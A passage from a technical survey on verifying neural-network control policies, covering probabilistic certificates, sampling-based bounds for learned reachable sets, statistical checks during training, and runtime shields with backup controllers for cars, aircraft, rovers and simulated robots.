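| Collision avoidance | 80%, 252 s | 99%, 391 s | 99.9999%, 227 s | 99.9999%, 137 s |

The logarithm accounts for most of the improvement. With both changes, a higher threshold takes little or no extra time. The linear system took 47 seconds at 80 percent and 42 seconds at 99.9999 percent.

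Adding state variables is a bigger obstacle than raising the threshold, because each new variable multiplies the number of cells. With three variables, the full method reached 99.9999 percent on a triple integrator in about eight minutes, but only 99.99 percent on a planar robot. With four variables, it reached 99.99 percent within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs. The method also needs some tuning, because when Badings and colleagues started from policies trained with four other reinforcement learning algorithms, no single choice of training settings worked for all of them.

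### What remains when 99.9 percent is out of reach

Suppose the requirement for collision avoidance is 99.9 percent and the engineer has only the version without the logarithm, which certifies only 99 percent. The weakened guarantee allows one run in 100 to fail instead of one in 1,000, but it still holds from every starting state and without a time limit. The shortfall is weak evidence of what policies can achieve on this task, since the full method certified 99.9999 percent.

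Because training also changes the policy, the 99 percent proof covers only the policy from the successful run, not the one left by the failed attempt at 99.9 percent. The certificate from the failed attempt may still be useful. At 99.9 percent, V has to fall on average wherever it is below 1,000. If it does so only where it is below 100 but meets the other two conditions, it is a valid RASM for 99 percent, and the engineer gets that guarantee for the failed attempt's policy without further training. In general, if w is the lowest value of V at which the decrease fails, the certified probability is 1 − 1/w, which is only 50 percent when w = 2.

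The probability in these proofs is taken over the noise alone, and the proofs assume that the noise distribution is correct. In the halving example, suppose the real chance of halving is 3/5 instead of 3/4. Then V(x) = x rises by 10 percent per step on average, and the true failure probability increases from 0.4 percent to 9.6 percent, above the certified limit of 5 percent.

A certificate can tolerate some error in the noise model. V(x) = x still falls on average as long as the chance of halving is above 2/3. V(x) = x^1.5, which proved the higher probability, requires a chance above 0.739, so it has almost no room for error. An engineer who doubts the noise model may well prefer the certificate with the lower proven probability. Badings and colleagues leave robustness to changes in the dynamics to future work.

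### A learned value function and the set it claims is safe

If the system has no noise but too many state variables for a grid, simulation is an alternative. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, apply it to policies that come from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. This method gives every state a value, the smallest margin to danger that the best possible control can maintain. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the unsafe set, negative inside it. Then

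V(x, t) = max over controls of (min of l over the trajectory from time t to T).

Some control keeps the system safe until T if and only if V is positive at the start. In Lin and Bansal's main example, three cars drive at constant speed and can only steer, and l is the smallest distance between any two of them, minus 0.25.

The value function solves the equation

min{∂V/∂t + max over u of (∇V · f(x, u)), l(x) − V} = 0,

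with V = l at time T. The second term keeps V from exceeding the current margin. The first keeps V constant along the best trajectory until the margin becomes the limit. The equation also yields a policy, which at every moment chooses the action u that raises V fastest.

Solvers normally work on a grid, but a grid over the nine variables that describe the three cars would need far too many points. A tool called DeepReach instead trains a neural network to satisfy the equation. The network provides an approximate value function, a policy, and a set of states classified as safe because their learned value is positive.

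Some of those states are unsafe because the network has errors. Lin and Bansal correct for this by shrinking the set to the states whose learned value exceeds a level δ. If δ is the highest learned value of any state from which the policy fails, every state with a higher value is safe. Suppose four states have learned values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the policy fails only from the one at 0.2. Setting δ to 0.2 excludes that state, but also the safe one at 0.1. A single unsafe state with a high learned value can therefore remove much of the set. An earlier version of the method was especially sensitive to this because it accepted a set only if no sampled state in it failed.

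### Allowing for a few violating samples

The newer method accepts some failures and weakens the claim to match. It draws N random states from the shrunken set, simulates the policy from each, and counts the number k that fail. Let e be a limit on the unsafe share of the set and β the acceptable chance of a misleading sample. The limit is valid with probability at least 1 − β if

Σ C(N, i) eⁱ (1 − e)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k,

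where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures when exactly a share e of the set is unsafe. For k = 0, this is the formula for clean samples from the previous section. With 10,000 samples and β = 0.001, no failures give a limit of 0.07 percent, five failures 0.16 percent and ten failures 0.24 percent.

The share e is measured over starting states in the set, drawn in the same way as the samples, and β is the probability that the draw of samples gives a limit on e that is too low. Lin and Bansal set β to 10⁻¹⁶, which takes few extra samples. For one learned solution, 731 of 3,684,118 samples failed, a rate of 0.020 percent. The upper limit on the failure rate is 0.021 percent at 90 percent confidence and about 0.027 percent at β = 10⁻¹⁶.

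Because β is so small, it is also safe to try many levels δ and keep the best. Even after a million attempts, the chance that any of the limits is wrong would be at most 10⁻¹⁰.

As printed, Lin and Bansal's theorem bounds the fraction of states from which no controller could keep the system safe. Its proof shows, more usefully, that the learned policy itself is unsafe from at most a fraction e of states.

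Lin and Bansal derive the result in two ways. Scenario optimization finds the best solution that satisfies a set of sampled constraints and bounds the chance that the solution will violate a new one. Here, each state's score is the negative of its simulated margin, and the method discards the k failures and finds the smallest number that is at least as large as every remaining score. Conformal prediction sorts the same scores and picks a cut-off with all but k of them at or below it. Both methods give the same number and formula. Lin and Bansal also prove more generally that split conformal prediction, the common version with held-out samples, is a special case of scenario optimization.

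### Three cars and a landing rocket

For the three cars, requiring a set with no violating samples gave a safe volume of 0.56, with 99.999 percent of the set guaranteed to be safe. Allowing some violations increased the volume by 45 percent, to 0.81, but lowered the guaranteed share to 99.974 percent, making the limit on the unsafe share 26 times as high.

Whether that is a good trade depends on where the system starts. The unsafe states are probably mostly in the newly added region, since none of the samples from the smaller set were unsafe. If all of them were there, up to 0.08 percent of that region could be unsafe, three times the average for the whole set. A car that usually starts there would fail more often than that average. And since this model has no noise, every run from the same unsafe state would fail.

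A second technique recovers part of the lost volume without weakening the claim or changing the policy. Lin and Bansal simulate the policy from many states and retrain the value network on the margins the policy achieved. Errors that make a state look too dangerous get a weight of 0.001, because the errors that matter for safety make a state look too safe. Lin and Bansal then verify the new set with the sampling formula. The table gives the safe volumes for an unsafe share of at most 0.01 percent and β = 10⁻¹⁶.

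| Task | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

In the rocket tasks, being safe means reaching the landing zone and, in the last task, also avoiding the no-go zones. In that last task, the original value function gave no usable set, although the same policy turned out to be safe when started from a sizeable set of states. The check failed spuriously because the network ranked unsafe states above safe ones, so no level δ could separate them, and not because of loose bounds from a relaxed verifier. In the simpler landing task, trajectories from many of the recovered states leave the region on which the network was trained. Outside that region, the network's values were wrong but the policy still worked.

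### Random errors and worst-case errors

Lin and Bansal assume that the policy receives the exact state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) drops this assumption. It allows the estimation error to take any value within fixed bounds at any moment, and computes the value function for the worst-case error.

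Their first case is an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates its offset and heading from camera images, and a simple formula with two constants turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and set the bounds to cover a chosen share of them. The proof succeeded for bounds that covered up to 99.68 percent of the errors. At 99.7 percent, it failed with the original constants but succeeded with others.

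The 99.68 percent figure is the share of test images whose errors lie within the bounds, not the probability of a safe run. The proof covers a run only if every image's error lies within the bounds. If the aircraft used ten images per second and their errors were independent, only 53 percent of 20-second runs would meet this condition. The proof doesn't cover the other runs, though they would probably be safe too, since one large error rarely steers an aircraft off a runway.

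The second case is a lunar rover that drives in the dark. Its position error may grow by 0.1 metres per second in each direction until the rover turns on its headlights. Lin and colleagues verified a planning algorithm and a neural network that imitates it. They used α,β-CROWN to bound the network's actions for all possible errors. The network's set of possibly unsafe states was larger than the planner's, partly because the network imitates the planner imperfectly and partly because the bounds are loose.

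For the planner, they also simulated 10,000 trajectories with random errors from each grid state. The simulations found no collision from many states where the exact calculation found one. Random errors partly cancel out, while a collision may require errors that all point the same way. Such collisions may be too rare to matter if the rover's errors are random and independent. But they may be common if its camera tends to drift in one direction for several seconds, and only the worst-case proof accounts for them.

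However, the worst-case proof requires a grid, so it is limited to systems with a few state variables. For those systems, it is fairly tight. On a simplified rover task, the set-based tool NNV 2.0 computed unsafe sets 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as those from the proof.

### Sampling as part of training

Work from 2026 puts statistical checks inside the training loop. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, define a scenario as a starting state together with a whole sequence of disturbances. Their algorithm works as follows:

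1. Train the policy on a finite set of scenarios by an evolutionary strategy, which tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well.
2. Simulate the policy on new random scenarios.
3. If any of them violates the specification, add it to the training set and return to step 1. If enough samples pass, stop.

The method gives an upper bound e on the probability of a violation, with confidence 1 − β. The guarantee is weaker than a RASM's in one respect. Because the probability is taken over starting states and disturbances together, a policy could fail from a few starting states under every disturbance and still pass. But the method needs only a simulator and no formula for f, so it can handle far more complex systems.

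The most demanding test was Humanoid, a simulated human-like body that has to run without falling. SMC-ES certified a total reward of at least 12,240, among the highest in the literature. Curcio and colleagues write that the policy guarantees the body never falls, whatever its initial state. Their certificate supports the slightly weaker claim that it falls in at most a share e of scenarios. They also found that published policies from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a popular collection, generally failed the safety requirements implicit in the policies' own rewards.

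The statistical theorem behind SMC-ES applies to a single verification attempt. The algorithm may return to step 2 many times, so a joint guarantee over all attempts requires the same correction as preimage estimation with many boxes.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, use the same loop to enlarge the set of starting states. They begin with a small ellipsoid estimated to be safe using a linear model of the system, train and verify a policy there, then expand the ellipsoid and repeat. The final regions had 6.14 times the volume of mathematically certified ones for a pole on a cart, and 224 times the volume for a quadrotor. As with the regions of attraction, these volume ratios exaggerate the difference. If the quadrotor model has the usual twelve state variables, both final regions are only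 about 1.6 times as wide in each direction as the certified ones. The guarantees also differ, since the larger regions may contain some unsafe starting states.

### When the real system differs from the simulator

An error in the assumed distribution of starting states affects the bound only once, as it does for the inputs of a single decision, but errors in the assumed disturbances can compound at each step. If some gusts are up to 1.1 times as likely at every step as the simulator assumes, a particular sequence of gusts over 50 steps can be 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely. A certified limit of 0.01 percent then guarantees only that the failure probability is at most about 1.2 percent. The real increase will usually be much smaller than this worst case, but guaranteeing a very low failure probability still depends on a very accurate noise model.

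If the equations of motion are wrong, there is no such factor. A trajectory that passes in simulation may crash in reality, and more samples from the same simulator will not reveal the error. A β of 10⁻¹⁶ accounts only for bad luck in sampling, which at that level is a far smaller risk than a mistake in the simulator.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo also tested their policies on a physical cart with a pole and a physical quadrotor, under normal conditions and with strong disturbances. The final policies were more robust than the comparison controllers and did better than policies from the first training stage, which had smaller verified regions. They conclude that the size of the verified region is a useful sign of whether a policy is ready for deployment. That seems reasonable for choosing between policies, but the certified probability doesn't carry over to the hardware. Certifying the hardware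 would require test runs on the real system, and even a 0.1 percent limit on the probability of failure would take thousands of them.

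## Handing over to a backup controller where the policy is unproved

A policy that fails its specification can still be part of a safe system. A monitor checks each action that the policy proposes, and a backup controller replaces the action if the monitor cannot confirm that it is safe. Together, the monitor and the backup controller are called a shield.

In the one-dimensional example, with starts in [0.8, 1.2], the safe policy u = −0.5x₀ can serve as the backup for the unsafe policy u = −0.2x₀. The monitor computes x₁ = x₀ + u for the unsafe policy's action and switches to the backup if x₁ exceeds the limit of 0.7. At x₀ = 1.2, the unsafe policy outputs −0.24, which would give x₁ = 0.96, so the monitor uses the backup's action of −0.6 instead and x₁ is 0.6. The system with the backup meets its full specification, although the unsafe policy alone does not. But if the starts are uniformly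 distributed, the backup acts in 81 percent of cases, so the unsafe policy contributes little.

### What a safe handover requires

To keep a system safe over many steps, a monitor has to check more than whether the next state is safe. In the earlier example, the car at distance 4 with speed 4 hasn't hit the wall yet, but no action can prevent a collision. The monitor therefore needs a safe set, which contains no unsafe states and is invariant under the backup. The system must start in this set, and the monitor accepts an action only if the next state will also be in it. The backup can then take over at any step and keep the system safe.

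The check also has to finish before the action is due. If the check is late but the backup's action is ready, the system can use that action, because the previous check already showed that the current state is in the safe set.

Finally, the model has to include the real system's behaviour. The monitor uses the model to predict the next state, so if the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, the car may leave the safe set before the monitor reacts. The model can include bounded disturbances, such as wind, but then the next state must be in the safe set for every disturbance within the bounds.

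### Turning a proved envelope into a specification

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses such a safe set to verify the network itself. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies the allowed actions in each state. The envelope usually allows many actions, so a network can choose among them for comfort or energy use.

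One of their examples is a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. Let d be the distance between them and c the speed at which the gap closes. The car can brake by up to B and updates its action at least every T seconds. Under full braking, the gap shrinks by c²/(2B) before the speeds match, so the safe set is

d > 0 and d ≥ c²/(2B).

Full braking is always allowed. Keeping the current speed is allowed if d − cT > c²/(2B), because the car will still have enough room to brake at the next update. Similar inequalities cover the other accelerations.

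Teuber and colleagues set the maximum braking B to 100 and the control interval T to 0.1. Suppose the distance d is 5 and the closing speed c is 25. The car needs a distance of 3.125 to brake, so it is in the safe set. If it kept its speed for one more interval, only 2.5 would remain, which is too little, so the envelope forbids that. If it braked at 22 for the interval, it would have a distance of 2.61 left and a closing speed of 22.8, from which it needs 2.60 to brake. The envelope therefore allows any braking from about 22 to 100.

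VerSAILLE connects the envelope to a network in three steps:

1. Prove that a system following the envelope never leaves the safe set. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that control continuously moving systems, so it also covers the motion between updates.
2. Convert the envelope into a formula that takes a state and a proposed action, and is true only if the envelope allows that action. A tool called ModelPlex does this automatically.
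3. Use a network verifier to check that the network's action makes the formula true in every state of the safe set.

If the last step succeeds, the network never takes an action that the envelope forbids, so the safety proof also applies to the network, with no time limit. The verifier needs to analyse only one network call, as in a step-wise check, because the specification already accounts for the motion.

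### Listing every region where the network fails

The formula contains terms such as c², while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which encloses the nonlinear terms between piecewise-linear bounds and splits the problem into queries that an existing verifier can handle. When the verifier returns a counterexample, Mosaic computes the region around it in which no ReLU neuron switches between active and inactive. The network is linear there, so an exact solver can determine whether the region contains a violation of the original formula.

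Mosaic is sound and complete for ReLU networks. It can continue until it has found every region that contains a violation, so the policy is proved safe everywhere else. Engineers can use these regions for retraining or to decide where a backup controller must take over.

The formula from step 2 can also serve as the monitor. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Reinforcement Learning* points out that ModelPlex formulas take little computation to evaluate, because the difficult reasoning about differential equations happens beforehand. The paper proposes combining them with the counterexample regions to block unsafe actions. It also suggests including the formulas in the training reward, so that the policy learns to stay within the envelope and the backup takes over less often.

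### A car, an aircraft advisory system and a Zeppelin

For the car, Teuber and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons. It chose forbidden actions for about 3 percent of inputs, and one of these inputs, near d = 5 and c = 25, led to a crash. They retrained the network, starting about 13 percent of the training runs in the counterexample regions. After two rounds, violations remained only at distances up to 0.08 and closing speeds up to 2. This region is about four millionths of the range of distances and speeds they analysed, and an emergency-braking backup takes over there. With that backup, the system is safe for a trip of any length.

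Verifying the retrained network outside this region took 124 seconds. Teuber and colleagues also tried four closed-loop tools on the original network, covering only 0.009 percent of the states. One of them, NNV, proved safety for 0.1 seconds of driving after 711 seconds of computation, and the other three reached no conclusion. The comparison favours VerSAILLE somewhat, because it leaves out the work of proving the envelope. The modelled car also seems to brake unrealistically hard. The benchmark gives no units of length, but in metres and seconds its braking limit of 100 would be roughly ten times what an ordinary car can achieve.

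The main case study is VCAS, which uses a separate network for each previous advisory. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons. Teuber and colleagues used a proved envelope from earlier work on aircraft and analysed encounters in which the intruder flies level.

| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 h |
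| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 h |

In one counterexample, the pilot has been told to climb and the network changes the advice from climb to descend. Six seconds later, the two aircraft come dangerously close. The exact solver was needed for one of the two positive results, because linear bounds alone gave spurious counterexamples for "do not climb".

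The positive results don't cover "clear of conflict" advisories, and Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for these two networks as well when the intruder was climbing or descending. Once the advisory changes to one of the other six, an unsafe network takes over. A monitor could guard the listed regions, but Teuber and colleagues did not build one for the aircraft.

The third case is a Zeppelin that must avoid obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, its network flew for 30,000 steps without a crash, but verification still found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The failures require particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occurred in the simulation because it drew each gust at random.

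### A simpler program as the backup

VerSAILLE needs an envelope that someone has already proved. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, generate both the backup and its safe set automatically. Their backup is a short program that imitates the network. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, one such program is

action = −12.05η − 5.87ω.

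Their algorithm adjusts the program's coefficients until its actions are close to the network's on simulated trajectories, with a large penalty for reaching unsafe states. It then searches for a polynomial barrier function that proves the program stays in a safe set. If the search fails, the algorithm halves the width of the set of starting states and tries again. It adds further programs, each with its own safe set, until they cover all the original starting states. The procedure may never finish, but it succeeded on all 15 benchmarks.

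At run time, the program takes over whenever the network's action would move the system out of the safe set. Zhu and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each benchmark. The next table shows five of the harder benchmarks. Its last two columns give the average number of steps until the system settles.

| Benchmark | Failures without shield | Interventions | Extra running time | Network with shield | Program alone |
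|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart with pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shield prevented every failure. It increased running time by 2 to 21 percent across the 15 benchmarks. Even for the oscillator, it replaced fewer than 2 percent of the network's actions.

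The last two columns also show why an unproved network can be worth keeping when a proved program is available. The network with the shield settled faster than the program alone on every benchmark, and almost three times as fast on the cart. Zhu and colleagues don't give the settling time of the network without the shield, so we don't know how much performance the shield sacrifices. Some loss is likely for the oscillator, where about a quarter of the interventions overrode safe decisions. In the platoon, the network often repeated its mistake right after a correction, so the program had to intervene several times in a row.

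A more complex polynomial can describe a larger safe set and reduce unnecessary interventions, but it takes longer to evaluate. In a separate test on the self-driving car, raising the polynomial's degree from 4 to 8 cut interventions by 4 percent and increased the extra running time from 7 to 27 percent. For the pendulum, the same change cut interventions by 24 percent and increased the extra running time by one percentage point.

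The proofs apply to a simplified model that advances in steps of 0.01 seconds, so, unlike VerSAILLE's, they don't cover the motion between steps. A change in the physical system also requires a new proof, and someone has to notice the change first. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier, their algorithm produced a new shield in 581 seconds, while training a network of the same size took at least 1,500 seconds. The new shield prevented all 77 failures.

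### Calling the shield only where it is needed

Some shields take far more computation than the policy they protect. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) therefore switch the shield off wherever they can prove the policy safe. They tested this on two navigation tasks. In Particle World, an agent moves in two dimensions, and in Mapless Navigation, a robot finds its way using only local sensors.

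None of the more than 250 policies trained for each task was safe for every input. The five best policies for Particle World had no collisions in 100 random trials, yet verification found unsafe inputs for all five. A full shield, which checks every action, prevented the collisions that occurred without it in longer tests. It replaced only 5 to 11 percent of the actions.

Before deployment, their method divides the inputs into regions and finds out where the shield can stay off:

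1. ε-ProVe uses samples to divide the input space into probably safe boxes and boxes with unsafe inputs.
2. Marabou formally verifies the probably safe boxes. Any box with a counterexample moves to the unsafe group.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe boxes, of which Particle World had about 60,000, so that the system can quickly look up whether the current input is in one of them.

Merging can put some safe inputs into an unsafe region, but this only makes the shield run more often than necessary. The table gives the range over five policies for each task, with computing time relative to the same policy without a shield.

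| Measure | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time, full shield | 31.1 to 40.0 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Computing time, guided shield | 13.1 to 21.5 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Steps with guided shield active | 28.6 to 44.5% | 1.3 to 61.7% |
| Time saved by guided shield | 40.7 to 64.8% | 20.5 to 71.1% |

The largest savings were in Mapless Navigation, where Corsi and colleagues skipped the verification with Marabou to save time. The only evidence that a region is safe with the shield off is therefore ε-ProVe's sampling. In Particle World, they ran the verification, which took about two hours per policy, so the guided shield keeps the full guarantee.

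The absolute computing times don't generalize well to other shields, because Corsi and colleagues gave theirs 1,000 logical formulas to check. The relative savings are more informative, but they are averages. Suppose a policy needs 1 millisecond per decision and the full shield raises this to 40. The guided shield might reduce the average to 14 milliseconds, but a step in an unsafe region would still take about 40. The guided shield therefore saves computation and energy but doesn't allow a tighter deadline for each decision.

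Corsi and colleagues do not report how much the shield reduces reward. They acknowledge that its replacement actions are safe but may not be the best safe actions available.

### A learned backup with a probabilistic guarantee

The backups described so far keep the system safe with certainty under their models. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) instead use a learned backup policy and accept a small probability of failure. They train one policy to earn reward and another, the backup, to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. At step t, the shield allows the proposed action only if taking it and then following the backup would keep the probability of a violation below a limit rₜ.

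Let r be the total probability of failure that the user accepts. By the main theorem, the system fails with probability at most r if the backup's own risk from every starting state is below r and the limits rₜ add up to at most r. For a run of 100 steps, each limit could be r/100.

These two conditions don't guarantee that the total probability of a crash is at most r. Take a run of two steps with r = 10 percent and a limit of 5 percent per step. Suppose every action at the start has a 9 percent chance of causing a crash, and the backup carries no risk after that. The shield rejects the reward-seeking policy's first action because 9 percent is above the limit, so the backup acts, with the same 9 percent risk. At the second step, the reward-seeking policy proposes an action with a 4 percent risk, which the shield allows. The total probability of a crash is 1 − 0.91 × 0.96, or 12.6 percent.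 The proof leaves out the risk that the backup adds before the reward-seeking policy takes over. A correct bound is the backup's risk at the start plus the sum of the limits, which is always below 2r. Choosing limits small enough to keep this total at or below r restores the guarantee.

Calculating these risks requires the exact transition probabilities. In four small test environments where these were known, RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield, an earlier method with a formal guarantee. RECREG's success rate met the requirement in three of them. In the fourth it was 95.1 percent, below the required 96, which Goodall and Belardinelli treat as sampling error.

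If the probabilities are unknown, RECREG can estimate them from experience, but the formal guarantee then needs an enormous amount of data. The required number of visits to every pair of state and action grows with

(H/rₜ)² × number of states,

where H is the number of steps within which a dangerous action must reveal its risk. With 100 states, H = 10 and a 5 percent total risk spread evenly over 100 steps, this is 40 billion visits per pair, before a logarithmic factor. In the experiments, RECREG usually reached the required safety with much less data, so the theorem is probably very pessimistic.

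Goodall and Belardinelli also tried a version with neural networks on the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers and must surface for oxygen. This version scored higher than the comparison methods and had a low rate of violations. Its safety estimates come from a learned model of the game, so they are reliable only if that model is accurate.

### Whether it matters that the policy is unproved

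Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof of their program's safety doesn't carry over to the network. The corrected bound for RECREG would still hold if the reward-seeking policy chose actions at random. One can therefore object that such proofs concern the backup and the policy is no safer than before.

The objection is correct, but the claim that matters for deployment is about the whole system, because passengers are at risk from the car's actions, and the shield controls those. The shield can also work with a policy that is too large to verify, or one that changes with further training, as long as the safe set and the model remain valid.

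The policy's quality still matters, partly because a shield usually guarantees only that the system avoids unsafe states. If the policy keeps steering a vehicle towards an obstacle and the backup keeps braking, the vehicle may stay safe forever without reaching its goal. A backup that can reach the goal by itself doesn't fully solve this, because the policy may undo the backup's progress each time it regains control. One remedy is to leave the backup in control after its first intervention. A reach-avoid guarantee then also needs a proof that the backup reaches the goal from every state in the safe set, and a proof that the policy reaches it if the backup never intervenes. The proof about the policy would be unnecessary if the backup also took over permanently after a time limit.

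The guarantee also disappears if someone uses the policy without its shield. VerSAILLE depends less on the backup because the retrained cruise-control network is proved safe for all but a tiny part of the analysed states, so a failure of the backup would matter only there. In the systems of Zhu and colleagues and of Goodall and Belardinelli, nothing is proved about the policy, so a fault in the monitor could let an unsafe action through in any state.
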